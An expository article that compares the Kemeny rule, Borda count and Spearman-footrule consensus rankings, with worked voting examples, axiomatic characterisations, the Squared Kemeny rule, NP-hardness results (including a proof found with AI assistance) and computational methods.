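# Kemeny, Borda and Spearman-footrule consensus rankings: what each minimises and how they compare on real data

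## Rankings, pairwise counts and three ways to measure disagreement

Rank aggregation combines several rankings of the same items into a single ranking, often called a consensus ranking. The rankings may come from voters in an election, members of a jury, or the races in a season, where the championship table combines the results of each race into one order. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) also mentions combining university rankings, and *Spearman's footrule* (Sen, Salama and Quade, 2011) lists uses in genomics, where the items are genes.

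Computer scientists came to the problem through search engines. In *Rank aggregation methods for the Web*, Dwork, Kumar and colleagues reported at least 24 general-purpose search engines in February 2001 and asked how to merge their results into one list that would resist spam. Unlike an election, which has many voters and few candidates, this problem has a few judges ranking a great many items. Search engines also return only their top few hundred results, so the input rankings leave items out. Such partial lists need separate rules, and the definitions below are for complete rankings without ties.

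Borda proposed giving candidates points for their position on each ballot and adding up the points. He first presented his memoir, *On elections by ballot*, to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770, and it appeared in the Academy's volume for 1781. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet argued that a candidate who beats each of the others in a one-on-one majority vote should come first. According to Barnett, in *The French Connection*, both works were then forgotten until the twentieth century. In 1906 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the footrule, which compares two rankings by adding up the absolute differences in position. In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the input rankings. Peters calls this rule probably the most famous of all aggregation methods.

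The three methods that descend from this work can all be described as finding the ranking with the smallest total distance from the input rankings, but they measure distance differently. The Kemeny rule counts the pairs of items in opposite order, footrule matching adds up the absolute differences in position, and the Borda count adds up the squared differences in position. Borda himself described a points system rather than a minimisation, but a short proof shows that the two are equivalent.

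### Profiles, positions and pairwise counts

A profile is a collection of N input rankings of the same n items. An item's position in a ranking is its place counted from the top, so position 1 is the best. The ranking a>b>c puts a in position 1, b in position 2 and c in position 3. The pairwise count of a over b is the number of input rankings that place a above b. In a complete profile without ties, the counts of a over b and b over a add up to N.

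Borda's own example shows why voters should be asked for whole rankings, since first-place votes alone can elect a candidate who would lose to each of the others head to head. Of 21 electors, 8 put A first, 7 put B first and 6 put C first, so A wins under the ordinary method of counting first places. But the 13 electors who did not choose A all put A last, so A loses the pairwise counts against both B and C by 13 to 8. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third who is weaker than either.

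A Condorcet winner is an item that a majority of the rankings places above each other item, taken one at a time. A profile can have at most one, and it may have none. The standard illustration has three voters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* notes that Condorcet's original example was more complicated:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a>b>c |
| 2 | b>c>a |
| 3 | c>a>b |

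Voters 1 and 3 place a above b, voters 1 and 2 place b above c, and voters 2 and 3 place c above a. These 2-to-1 majorities form a majority cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Each voter's own order is consistent, but any consensus ranking of the three items has to overrule at least one of the majorities.

A table of positions does not determine the pairwise counts. In the same three votes, each item comes first once, second once and third once. Reversing every ballot gives c>b>a, a>c>b and b>a>c, which leaves that table unchanged but reverses every majority. The pairwise counts do not determine the positions either. The rankings a>b>c and c>b>a tie on every comparison, and so do b>a>c and c>a>b, but b is second in both rankings of the first pair and a is second in both rankings of the other. The Kemeny rule needs only the pairwise counts, and footrule matching needs only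 the positions. The Borda count can be computed from either because, as Borda noticed, an item's points equal, up to a constant, the number of pairwise comparisons it wins, summed over all the ballots.

### Three measures of disagreement

Write σ(i) for the position of item i in a ranking σ, and τ(i) for its position in another ranking τ.

The Kendall tau distance is the number of pairs of items that σ and τ put in opposite order. It is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring items that turns one ranking into the other.

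The footrule distance is the sum over all items of |σ(i) − τ(i)|, the number of places by which each item moves.

The squared displacement is the sum over all items of (σ(i) − τ(i))². Ansari and Rockel (2026), in *The exact Spearman rho–footrule region via optimal transport*, define it alongside the footrule distance, which sums |σ(i) − τ(i)| instead.

The rankings a>b>c and b>c>a order the pairs (a, b) and (a, c) differently but agree on (b, c), so their Kendall tau distance is 2. Item a drops two places while b and c each rise by one, so the footrule distance is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and the squared displacement is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Between a>b>c and its reversal, c>b>a, all three pairs disagree, so the Kendall tau distance is 3. Items a and c each move two places and b stays put, so the footrule distance is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 and the squared displacement is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8.

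| Distance from a>b>c to | Kendall tau | Footrule | Squared displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| b>c>a | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| c>b>a | 3 | 4 | 8 |

The footrule puts b>c>a as far from a>b>c as the complete reversal, c>b>a, even though b>c>a keeps b above c. The other two measures give these two rankings different distances from a>b>c.

The footrule distance is always even. Positions add up to the same total in every ranking, so the total number of places that some items gain equals the total that others lose, and the footrule distance is the sum of these two equal numbers. The mathematician Noga Alon proved this at the age of twelve, according to the full title of *An Experimental (yet fully rigorous!) Study of a certain "Measure Of Disarray"* (2021). Its authors came across the distance as a way to compare rankings of countries in the Eurovision Song Contest, and learned from the statistician Persi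 Diaconis that Spearman had used it about a century earlier.

Three items leave little room for the measures to diverge. With ten items the differences are easier to see. Start from some ranking of ten and change it in four ways:

| Change | Kendall tau | Footrule | Squared displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap 1st with 2nd, 3rd with 4th, and so on (five swaps) | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Move the top item to the bottom; the rest rise one place | 9 | 18 | 90 |
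| Exchange the top and bottom items | 17 | 18 | 162 |
| Reverse the whole ranking | 45 | 50 | 330 |

In the top two rows, moving one item all the way down produces 1.8 times the distance of five small swaps under both Kendall tau and the footrule, but nine times the distance under squared displacement. The item that fell accounts for 81 of the 90 units of squared displacement. The footrule and Kendall tau differ in the middle two rows. Both changes involve 18 places of movement in total, so their footrule distances are equal, but the exchange reverses almost twice as many pairs because each of the two exchanged items passes every item between them.

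This fits the description in *Asymptotic representations for Spearman's footrule correlation coefficient* (2025), where the footrule captures the size of shifts in rank, Kendall's measure captures the consistency of order, and squaring the differences makes a measure less robust to extreme values. The paper also lists speed as an advantage of the footrule, which takes a number of steps proportional to n, while counting all pairs takes about n². The advantage is smaller than this comparison suggests, because simple data structures let the Kendall tau distance be computed in about n log n steps, as Dwork and colleagues point out.

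The bottom row shows the largest values possible for ten items. For n items, the maximum is n(n − 1)/2 for the Kendall tau distance, n²/2 for the footrule distance (rounded down when n is odd) and (n³ − n)/3 for the squared displacement. Statisticians often rescale these measures to get correlation coefficients. Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho both range from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones, and rho is 1 − 6S/(n³ − n), where S is the squared displacement. The usual footrule coefficient has a minimum of about −1/2. Rescaling doesn't affect a consensus ranking, because for a fixed number of items it leaves the order of the totals unchanged.

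Kemeny and his co-author J. Laurie Snell tried to determine from four axioms which of the three measures is right. *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* (Amodio, D'Ambrosio and Siciliano, 2014) sets out the axioms in full. First, the distance should be a metric, meaning that it is symmetric, is zero only between identical rankings, and is never greater between two rankings than the total distance through a third. Second, it should not depend on the names of the items. Third, if two rankings differ only within one unbroken stretch, the items outside that stretch should not affect the distance. Fourth, the smallest positive distance should be 1. Kemeny and Snell proved that exactly one measure satisfies all four axioms. It counts 2 for each pair of items ranked in opposite orders and 1 for each pair tied in only one of the rankings, so on rankings without ties it is twice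 the Kendall tau distance.

The metric axiom has an extra clause that rules out the footrule. When one ranking lies between two others, its distances to them must add up to the distance between them. For rankings without ties, a ranking lies between two others if it agrees with them on every pair where they agree with each other. Any ranking of a, b and c lies between a>b>c and c>b>a, because those two disagree on every pair. The distances from a>b>c to b>c>a and from b>c>a to c>b>a should therefore add up to the distance from a>b>c to c>b>a. Under the Kendall tau distance they do, since 2 + 1 = 3. Under the footrule they add up to 4 + 2 = 6, but the distance from a>b>c to c>b>a is only 4.

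Squared displacement is not a metric, because it violates the triangle inequality. It is 2 from a>b>c to b>a>c and 2 from b>a>c to b>c>a, but 6 from a>b>c directly to b>c>a, which is more than the two steps combined. It can still be used to find a consensus, just as the ordinary average minimises squared differences.

The axioms give only limited support for a measure that counts pairs, because the clause about betweenness defines "between" by pairs and so already leans towards such a measure. Someone who thinks that a fall of nine places is worse than a fall of one, whatever happens to the pairs, has no reason to accept that clause. *Priority Ranking and Consensus Formation*, published in *Management Science*, also starts from axioms about distance and proves that only one distance satisfies them, but it arrives at a different distance. Its consensus ranking comes from solving an assignment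 problem, as the footrule's does. I would not expect a third set of axioms to settle which distance to use.

### A profile of eleven voters

The differences between the measures carry over to the methods, and a small profile is enough to bring them out. Eleven voters rank three items:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a>b>c |
| 5 | b>c>a |
| 3 | a>c>b |

Counting how often each item lands in each position gives:

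| Item | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| b | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| c | 0 | 8 | 3 |

And the pairwise counts are:

| Comparison | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 6 | 5 |
| a over c | 6 | 5 |
| b over c | 8 | 3 |

Item a beats both of the others, so it is the Condorcet winner and there is no majority cycle. Six of the eleven voters put a first and the other five put it last, so it wins each comparison by a single vote. Item b beats c by a much wider margin. Item c is nobody's first choice and is second on eight ballots.

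The Kemeny rule, the Borda count and footrule matching produce three different rankings from these eleven votes, and they differ in how much the five last places count against *a*.

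## What the Kemeny rule minimises

The Kemeny rule selects the ranking with the lowest Kemeny cost, which is the total Kendall tau distance to all the input rankings. In the eleven-voter example, the ranking a>b>c matches three ballots exactly, is at distance 2 from each of the five b>c>a ballots, and is at distance 1 from each of the three a>c>b ballots. Its Kemeny cost is therefore 3 × 0 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 13.

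### Three ways to write the cost

Every unit of that 13 stands for one voter who disagrees with the candidate ranking about one pair of items. Counting pair by pair instead of ballot by ballot therefore gives the same total. Write v(x, y) for the pairwise count of x over y. A ranking that puts x above y contradicts the v(y, x) voters who put y above x, so

Kemeny cost = the sum of v(y, x) over all pairs in which the ranking puts x above y.

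For a>b>c, five voters rank b above a, five rank c above a and three rank c above b, which again totals 13. The formula no longer includes positions, so the Kemeny rule needs only the pairwise counts.

A third form separates the part of the cost that no ranking can avoid. Whichever way a ranking orders a pair, it contradicts at least the smaller of the two pairwise counts. If it sides with the minority, it contradicts the larger count, which is the smaller count plus the majority's margin. So

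Kemeny cost = the sum of the smaller counts of all pairs + the sum of the margins of the majorities overruled.

The first term is the same for every ranking, and Peters drops it. The rule then chooses the ranking that minimises the total margin of the majorities it overrules. For the eleven voters, the first term is 5 + 5 + 3 = 13, and the margins are 1 for a over b, 1 for a over c and 5 for b over c.

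| Ranking | Votes contradicted on (a, b), (a, c), (b, c) | Majorities overruled, with margins | Kemeny cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a>b>c | 5 + 5 + 3 | none | 13 |
| b>a>c | 6 + 5 + 3 | a over b (1) | 14 |
| b>c>a | 6 + 6 + 3 | a over b (1), a over c (1) | 15 |
| a>c>b | 5 + 5 + 8 | b over c (5) | 18 |
| c>a>b | 5 + 6 + 8 | a over c (1), b over c (5) | 19 |
| c>b>a | 6 + 6 + 8 | all three (7) | 20 |

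The Kemeny ranking is a>b>c. The five ballots that rank a last add only five votes against it in each of its two comparisons, and a wins both. The disagreements with any ranking and with its reversal add up to 33, the number of pairwise comparisons on all the ballots, so minimising disagreement is the same as maximising agreement.

### Removing cycles from the majority graph

The third form is a graph problem. Each item is a point, and wherever a majority prefers x to y, an arrow, or arc, runs from x to y with the margin as its weight. If the items are listed in a column in the order of a candidate ranking, the arcs that point upwards are the majorities that the ranking overrules. Reversing them makes every arc point downwards, so no cycle remains. Conversely, if reversing some set of arcs removes every cycle, then some ranking has all the arcs pointing downwards after the reversal, and it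 overrules exactly the majorities in that set. Finding a Kemeny ranking therefore means finding the set of arcs with the smallest total weight whose reversal removes all cycles, which computer scientists call the weighted feedback arc set problem.

The Kemeny rule breaks a single cycle at its weakest majority, but it may not do so when cycles overlap. Suppose a beats b by 6 votes, b beats both c and d by 8, c and d each beat a by 4, and c ties with d. One cycle runs from a through b and c back to a, and the other runs from a through b and d back to a. The weakest majorities are those of c over a and d over a, and overruling both gives a total overruled margin of 8 votes. Overruling the larger majority of a over b breaks both cycles with a total of only 6. The Kemeny rankings are therefore b>c>d>a and b>d>c>a.

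Voters can produce any such graph if all the margins are even. The ballots a>b>c>d and d>c>a>b both rank a above b and cancel out on every other pair, so together they create only a margin of 2 for a over b. Fifteen such pairs of ballots produce the graph just described. Every feedback arc set problem can therefore be posed as a Kemeny problem, so finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard.

### Majority winners come first

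Swapping two neighbouring items in a ranking changes the order of only that pair. If the lower item beats the upper one by a majority, the swap reduces the Kemeny cost by the margin. So no item in a Kemeny ranking is directly below an item that it beats.

This implies that a Condorcet winner comes first. It beats every other item, so in any lower position it would be directly below an item it beats.

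The same swap shows that the Kemeny rule satisfies the extended Condorcet criterion. Suppose majorities prefer every item in a group to every item outside it, but a ranking does not put the whole group on top. Somewhere in that ranking, an item outside the group is directly above an item in it. Swapping the two reduces the total number of pairwise disagreements with the input rankings, so the original ranking was not a Kemeny ranking.

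Truchon's *An Extension of the Condorcet Criterion and Kemeny Orders* proposed the extended criterion in terms of cycles: if a majority places x above y and no majority cycle includes both, x should finish above y. When there are no cycles or tied pairs, this determines the whole ranking, and the total number of pairwise disagreements is the sum of the smaller counts, as it is for the eleven voters. Cycles do occur in practice, and Davenport and Kalagnanam's *A Computational Study of the Kemeny Rule for Preference Aggregation* cites Truchon's study of Olympic figure skating, where 9 of 23 skaters were in cycles.

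### The axioms of Young and Levenglick

Many rules elect a Condorcet winner, but Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that only the Kemeny rule does so while also satisfying two other conditions. They consider rules that return a set of consensus rankings, normally containing just one.

- **Neutrality.** The rule treats all items alike, so renaming the items in the ballots renames them in the result and changes nothing else.
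- **Consistency.** If two separate groups of voters have at least one consensus ranking in common, the consensus rankings of the combined group are exactly the ones they have in common.
- **The Condorcet property.** If a majority prefers x to y, no consensus ranking puts y directly above x. If x and y tie, swapping them where they are neighbours turns one consensus ranking into another.

The swap argument above shows that the Kemeny rule has the Condorcet property. The rule is consistent because a ranking's total Kendall distance from two groups combined is the sum of its total distances from each. A ranking that minimises the total distance in each group therefore minimises it in the two combined, and any other ranking that ties with it overall must tie with it in each group. The Borda count is also neutral and consistent, but it lacks the Condorcet property.

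The harder part of the theorem is that no other rule qualifies. An early step in the proof shows that such a rule can depend only on margins. If two profiles have the same margins, adding a third profile with exactly opposite margins to either one leaves every pair tied, and the Condorcet property then makes every ranking a consensus ranking. By consistency, adding a fully tied profile to another profile doesn't change the result. All three profiles together must therefore give the same result as the first alone and as the second alone, so the first two give the same result. Young and Levenglick then work up from two items to any number. They also show that if the Condorcet property is weakened to cover only items that tie with all the others, just two more rules qualify: the Kemeny rule with its rankings reversed, and the rule that declares all rankings tied.

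Consistency here applies to whole rankings, so it doesn't guarantee that a candidate ranked first by two committees stays first when their votes are combined. Suppose one committee of ten has four members voting a>b>c, three voting b>c>a and three voting c>a>b. Its majorities form a cycle, and its Kemeny ranking is a>b>c, which goes against only the weakest majority, that of c over a. A second committee of five has three members voting a>c>b and two voting c>a>b, so its Kemeny ranking is a>c>b. Both committees rank a first. When their votes are combined, c beats both a and b by 8 votes to 7, so c comes first.

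The axiom permits this because the two committees agreed on a winner but not on a ranking. Young and Levenglick proved that no rule can avoid such cases if it always elects Condorcet winners. Someone who needs a single winner has a reason to reject the Condorcet property if they think that two groups with the same favourite should keep it when they merge. The theorem is a stronger argument for the Kemeny rule for someone who needs the whole ranking.

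### The most likely true ranking

A different defence of the Kemeny rule treats the input rankings as imperfect measurements of one correct ranking. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, traces this defence to Condorcet, who saw voters as judges who sometimes make mistakes. Young credits him with a statistically correct method for finding the most likely ranking, and this method is now known as the Kemeny rule.

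The derivation is short. In the Mallows model there is a central ranking τ, and a voter submits the ranking σ with probability

φ^d(σ, τ) / Z,

where d is the Kendall tau distance, φ is a number between 0 and 1, and Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra pair in the wrong order multiplies the probability by φ, so a small φ means accurate voters. Z depends on φ and on the number of items, but not on which ranking is the central one. If N voters are independent, the probability of their ballots is the product of N such terms. The exponents add up, giving

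φ^(Kemeny cost of τ) / Z^N.

Since φ is below 1, the likelihood is largest when the Kemeny cost is smallest. The Kemeny ranking is therefore the maximum-likelihood estimate of τ, and finding it does not require knowing φ.

The Mallows model can be derived by imagining a voter who judges every pair separately, gets each one right with the same probability p, and starts again whenever the judgements form a cycle. The resulting rankings follow the model with φ = (1 − p)/p. The model assumes that a correct ranking exists and that voters are equally accurate and err independently of one another. It also assumes that, apart from the effect of discarding cycles, a voter is as likely to misjudge the best item against the worst as to misjudge two neighbours.

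Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If voters differ in accuracy and each has a known φ, the same derivation gives a weighted Kemeny rule in which a ballot's weight is log(1/φ). The choice of distance matters more, because if the footrule distance or the squared displacement replaces Kendall tau distance in the exponent, the most likely ranking becomes the one that minimises that distance. The likelihood argument therefore supports the Kemeny rule only as far as there is evidence that real errors are distributed according to Kendall tau distance.

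Even under the Mallows model, the most likely ranking need not begin with the item most likely to be best. Young notes that the Borda count sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best item, and the eleven voters provide an example. If all six rankings were equally probable beforehand, then with φ = 0.5, a has a 57% probability of being the best item and b has 42%. With φ = 0.8, where voters judge a pair correctly only about 56% of the time, b leads by 44% to 41%, although a>b>c remains the most likely ranking. b overtakes a at a φ of about 0.68 because both rankings starting with b, at costs 14 and 15, fit the ballots fairly well, while a>c>b, at cost 18, fits them badly.

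### When several rankings tie

The Kemeny rule can return more than one ranking. In Condorcet's paradox, three voters submit the ballots a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b. All three are Kemeny rankings, because each contradicts one majority preference and has 4 pairwise disagreements with the ballots in total. With two voters, both ballots are Kemeny rankings, as is any other ranking that keeps every pairwise preference the voters share. If the two ballots are exact opposites, all n! rankings of the n candidates tie.

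With an odd number of voters and no majority cycle, the Kemeny ranking is unique, because it is the only ranking that overrules no majority. Otherwise, two rankings can tie because they differ only on pairs that the voters split evenly, or because they overrule different sets of majorities whose margins add up to the same total. The rule can return all the tied rankings, as in Young and Levenglick's definition, and choosing one of them requires a separate tie-breaking rule.

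Near-ties seem to me the larger practical concern, because the output doesn't show them. For the eleven voters, b>a>c has only one more pairwise disagreement with the votes than the Kemeny ranking does. If one a>b>c voter had voted b>a>c instead, b>a>c would have won. Reporting the runner-up and its total disagreements alongside the winner would reveal the near-tie.

### Bare majorities and the Squared Kemeny rule

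If more than half of the ballots give the same ranking, the Kemeny rule returns that ranking regardless of the other ballots, because a majority supports its order for every pair. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, object to this for rankings that combine several criteria. A traveller who asks a booking site to sort hotels by 60% price, 30% reviews and 10% location would get the ranking by price alone. They accept that this behaviour is desirable in elections and when the aim is to recover a true ranking from noisy reports.

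A criterion can dominate a Kemeny ranking with less than half the weight. Lederer and his co-authors ranked 25 cities by income per head (40%), air quality (30%) and sunshine (30%). The Kemeny rule produced four tied rankings, in which a few cities differed by one to three places. Slightly increasing the weight on income left only one. Its top five were the five richest cities in order of income: San Francisco, New York, Zurich, Dublin and Sydney, although Zurich and Dublin are among the five least sunny of the 25.

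Three of these cities form a majority cycle. Zurich beats Dublin on income and sunshine, and Dublin beats Sydney on income and air quality, each with 70% of the weight. Sydney beats Zurich on air quality and sunshine, with 60%. The Kemeny ranking reverses the weakest of these majorities and places Zurich first, Dublin second and Sydney third, which is also their order by income.

The remedy that Lederer and colleagues propose dates back to Kemeny, who suggested two rules together, a "median" that minimises the sum of the Kendall tau distances and a "mean" that minimises the sum of the squared distances. Young and Levenglick set the mean aside because it does not always rank a Condorcet winner first, and later work mostly ignored it. Lederer and colleagues revive it as the Squared Kemeny rule, which squares each voter's whole Kendall tau distance, whereas squared displacement squares the movement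 of each item.

For the eleven voters, a>b>c has a squared cost of 3 × 0² + 5 × 2² + 3 × 1² = 23. For b>a>c it is 3 × 1² + 5 × 1² + 3 × 2² = 20, the lowest of the six possible rankings. The winner changes because most of the disagreement with a>b>c comes from five voters at distance 2, and squaring gives larger distances more weight.

With two different input rankings, the Squared Kemeny rule divides their disagreements in proportion to their weights. Suppose the rankings disagree on d pairs and have weights w and 1 − w. For a ranking between them at distance x from the first, the weighted sum of squared distances is wx² + (1 − w)(d − x)², which is lowest at x = (1 − w)d, rounded to a whole number. For six hotels in New Haven, the price and review rankings disagreed on 10 pairs. With 70% of the weight on price, the result agreed with the price ranking on 7 of those pairs and the review ranking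 on 3. Lederer and colleagues proved that the Squared Kemeny rule is the only one that satisfies this proportionality together with neutrality, consistency and a mild continuity condition. The theorem parallels Young and Levenglick's, with proportionality in place of the Condorcet property.

The Kemeny and Squared Kemeny rules also differ when voters fall into opposing camps. In one simulation, 55% of the ballots came from a Mallows model centred on one ranking and 45% from a model centred on its reversal. The Kemeny rule returned the larger camp's central ranking when both camps were equally noisy, but the smaller camp's when that camp was much less noisy. The Squared Kemeny rule returned a ranking between the two central rankings in both cases.

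In the city example, the Squared Kemeny rule's top five are San Francisco, New York, Sydney, Toronto and Dubai, while Zurich drops to tenth and Dublin to eleventh.

The Squared Kemeny rule has two drawbacks. For the eleven voters, it puts a, the Condorcet winner, second. It also needs the complete ballots, because pairwise counts do not determine its result. For example, the ballots a>b>c and c>b>a tie on every pair, and so do b>a>c and c>a>b, but the squared distances from the ranking a>b>c sum to 9 in the first profile and 5 in the second. A table of pairwise counts is therefore enough to check a Kemeny ranking but not a Squared Kemeny one.

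The Squared Kemeny rule is also easier to manipulate. It can let a voter use a false ballot to move the result to a ranking that lies between the honest result and the voter's own, which the Kemeny rule never allows. In an example by Lederer and colleagues, supporters of b>a>c with one ninth of the total weight change the result from a>b>c to b>a>c by voting insincerely. Finding the best ranking under the Squared Kemeny rule is NP-hard, as it is under the Kemeny rule.

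Nor is the rule proportional in general. Ideally, a ranking with 10% of the weight would agree with the result on at least 10% of the pairs. Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, gives a counterexample with five items:

| Weight | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10% | a>b>c>d>e |
| 30% | a>e>d>c>b |
| 30% | b>e>d>c>a |
| 30% | c>d>e>b>a |

The Squared Kemeny rule returns e>d>c>b>a, the reverse of the first ranking. The two rankings therefore agree on none of the ten pairs, although they should agree on one.

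Lederer's alternative, the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, always meets the proportional guarantee, rounded down to a whole number of pairs. It gives the top place to the item with the most Borda points, reduces the weight of each input ranking according to how much it contributed to that item's score, and repeats with the remaining items. It does not minimise a total distance.

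## How a Kemeny ranking is computed

With three items, you can find the Kemeny ranking by calculating the cost of all six possible rankings, as in the table for the eleven voters. Ten items have 3,628,800 rankings and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. Better methods handle hundreds of items when the input rankings broadly agree. But the problem is NP-hard, which means that if an algorithm always solved it in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of items), polynomial-time algorithms would exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such algorithms exist.

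### How few rankings make the problem hard

In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick gave the first proof that computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, by reduction from the feedback arc set problem. The reduction encodes a graph as a set of ballots, and a large graph requires many ballots, so the proof did not show whether the problem is also hard for a small jury or a handful of search engines.

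A Kemeny ranking is easy to find when there are only one or two input rankings. A single input ranking is its own Kemeny ranking. If there are two, either one is a Kemeny ranking, because each pair they order differently adds one disagreement whichever way the consensus orders it.

In 2001 Dwork and colleagues proved that the problem is hard for four rankings and for every larger even number. Peters gives a simple reason why four are enough. Each arc from a to b can be split by a separate new item m into an arc from a to m and another from m to b. This doesn't change the number of arcs that must be reversed to remove all cycles, and four rankings can produce any graph whose arcs have been split this way.

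With an odd number of rankings, no two items can tie, so the majority graph has an arc between every two items. Such a graph is called a tournament. The feedback arc set problem was not known to be hard for tournaments until Noga Alon proved it in 2006, and Vincent Conitzer found a more direct proof soon afterwards. In 2019 Georg Bachmeier and colleagues showed that seven rankings can produce a slight variant of Conitzer's tournaments, so the problem is hard for seven rankings. Adding a ranking and its exact reversal changes no margin, so the problem is also hard for every larger odd number, leaving only the cases of three and five rankings open.

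Peters settled the cases of three and five rankings in July 2026, 25 years after Dwork and colleagues had asked about three. He had been asking language models about five rankings for some time, with little success. He then gave OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and colleagues, and told it not to try to produce Conitzer's tournaments with fewer voters. Working alone, it found a proof for five rankings in about 6 hours and 45 minutes. The same model then found a proof for three in roughly four more hours, starting from the first proof and some notes by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Peters simplified the construction with both models and wrote the paper himself. He also formalised the proof, with help from Claude models, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

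The proof starts from the maximum cut problem, which asks how to divide the points of a graph into a left and a right group so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Peters represents each point by six items, which the three voters rank as follows:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A>E>F>B>C>D |
| 2 | B>D>F>A>C>E |
| 3 | C>D>E>A>B>F |

All 15 pairs split 2 to 1. The majorities follow the alphabet, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. They contain three cycles, A>B>D>A, B>C>E>B and C>D>F>C, no two of which share a pair. Any ranking must overrule at least one majority in each cycle, so at least three in total. Exactly two rankings overrule only three, A>B>C>D>E>F and D>A>E>B>F>C. The point belongs to the left group in the first case and to the right group in the second.

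Peters then adds two items for each edge of the graph. One adds less to the Kemeny score if at least one end of the edge is in the left group, and the other adds less if at least one end is in the right group. Both reductions are possible only when the edge runs between the groups, so the size of the largest cut can be calculated from the lowest Kemeny score. To stop the added items from changing the order of the original six, he replaces each of the six with a large block of items. For a graph of ten points, each block has more than 14 million items, so the profiles in the proof look nothing like those from an election or a set of search results.

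Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, independently proved the same result with a similar construction. It also starts from maximum cut and uses six blocks with two possible orders for each point, but adds only one item for each edge, along with some padding blocks. Madarasi also proves that checking whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is hard even with three rankings. Deciding whether a given item comes first in some Kemeny ranking is probably harder still. Peters had thought this likely for three rankings but had not proved it.

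Madarasi also shows how much agreement is enough to make the problem easy. Suppose more than two thirds of the rankings agree on the order of each pair. If three of these majorities formed a cycle, fewer than a third of the rankings would reject each one, so at least one ranking would accept all three, but a ranking can't contain a cycle. The majorities therefore have no cycles, and the Kemeny ranking follows them. If the agreement on a pair can be two thirds or less, the problem is hard for every fixed number of rankings from three upwards. With four rankings, for example, it is easy when every pair splits at least 3 to 1, but hard when some pairs may split 2 to 2.

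### Building up from small sets

The difficulty of computing a Kemeny ranking comes from the number of items. The number of input rankings has little effect on the running time in practice, because a program needs to count the pairwise preferences only once.

Dynamic programming saves work by solving the problem for small sets of items and reusing the answers. Let K(S) be the lowest possible number of disagreements about pairs within a set S. Some item x comes last in S, and every voter who ranks x above another item y in S disagrees with that placement. So

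K(S) is the minimum, over all items x in S, of K(S without x) plus the sum of v(x, y) over the other items y in S.

For the eleven voters, the best order of each pair is a>b with 5 disagreements, a>c with 5 and b>c with 3. The lowest total for a given last item is the disagreements for the best order of the other two, plus those from placing the last item below each of them. Putting a last gives 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 disagreements, putting b last gives 5 + 5 + 8 = 18, and putting c last gives 5 + 5 + 3 = 13. The minimum is 13, so the Kemeny ranking is a>b>c.

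A set of n items has 2ⁿ subsets, about a million for 20 items and a billion for 30. In *Partial Kernelization for Rank Aggregation*, Betzler, Bredereck and Niedermeier used dynamic programming to rank the Formula 1 drivers in a season, with each race as an input ranking. The method ranked 19 drivers in less than a minute on a desktop computer, but did not finish within five minutes on their two largest seasons, which had up to 28 drivers.

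Another type of search takes longer the more the rankings disagree. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (Bredereck, 2009) gives one whose running time grows as 1.5079ᵏ, where k is the lowest Kemeny score. It is useful only when the rankings almost agree, because at k = 100 the bound is already about 7 × 10¹⁷ steps. On the Formula 1 data, searches of this type did worse than dynamic programming.

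### The integer program

The most successful method in the Formula 1 tests was integer programming, which solved every season in less than 31 seconds. An integer program describes a problem by whole-number variables and linear constraints, and general-purpose software can then solve it. Here the variable c(x, y) is 1 if x is above y in the consensus and 0 otherwise. The program minimises

the sum of v(y, x) · c(x, y) + v(x, y) · c(y, x) over all pairs {x, y},

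subject to two kinds of constraint:

c(x, y) + c(y, x) = 1 for every pair, and

c(x, y) + c(y, z) + c(z, x) ≥ 1 for every three items, in both directions around the cycle.

The second kind of constraint rules out three-item cycles. If all three variables were 0, y would be above x, z above y and x above z. Longer cycles need no constraints of their own because each contains a three-item cycle. For example, if a is above b, b above c, c above d and d above a, the consensus must put either b above d, which creates the cycle a, b, d, or d above b, which creates the cycle b, c, d. Davenport and Kalagnanam use the same argument to show that any longer cycle contains a three-item cycle if there are no ties.

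With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs and 323,400 of these three-item constraints. With 1,000 items there are more than 332 million, so even loading the problem into a solver takes a long time. Phung and Hamel (2025) report in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* that a commercial solver on its own becomes slow and unpredictable from about 100 items.

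Solvers begin with an easier problem, the linear relaxation, in which the variables can take any value from 0 to 1. Its solution may not describe a ranking, but its objective value is never higher than that of the best ranking. If every variable in the solution is 0 or 1, the solution is a Kemeny ranking. Otherwise, the solver usually has to fix one variable at 0 and then at 1, and solve the two smaller problems that result.

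### Branch and bound

Davenport and Kalagnanam developed a search based directly on the majority graph. At each step it takes the undecided pair with the largest margin, orders it as the majority does, and adds every other pairwise order that follows from the choices so far. Later it backtracks and tries the opposite order. The search can skip a branch if a lower bound shows that no ranking in it can beat the best one found so far.

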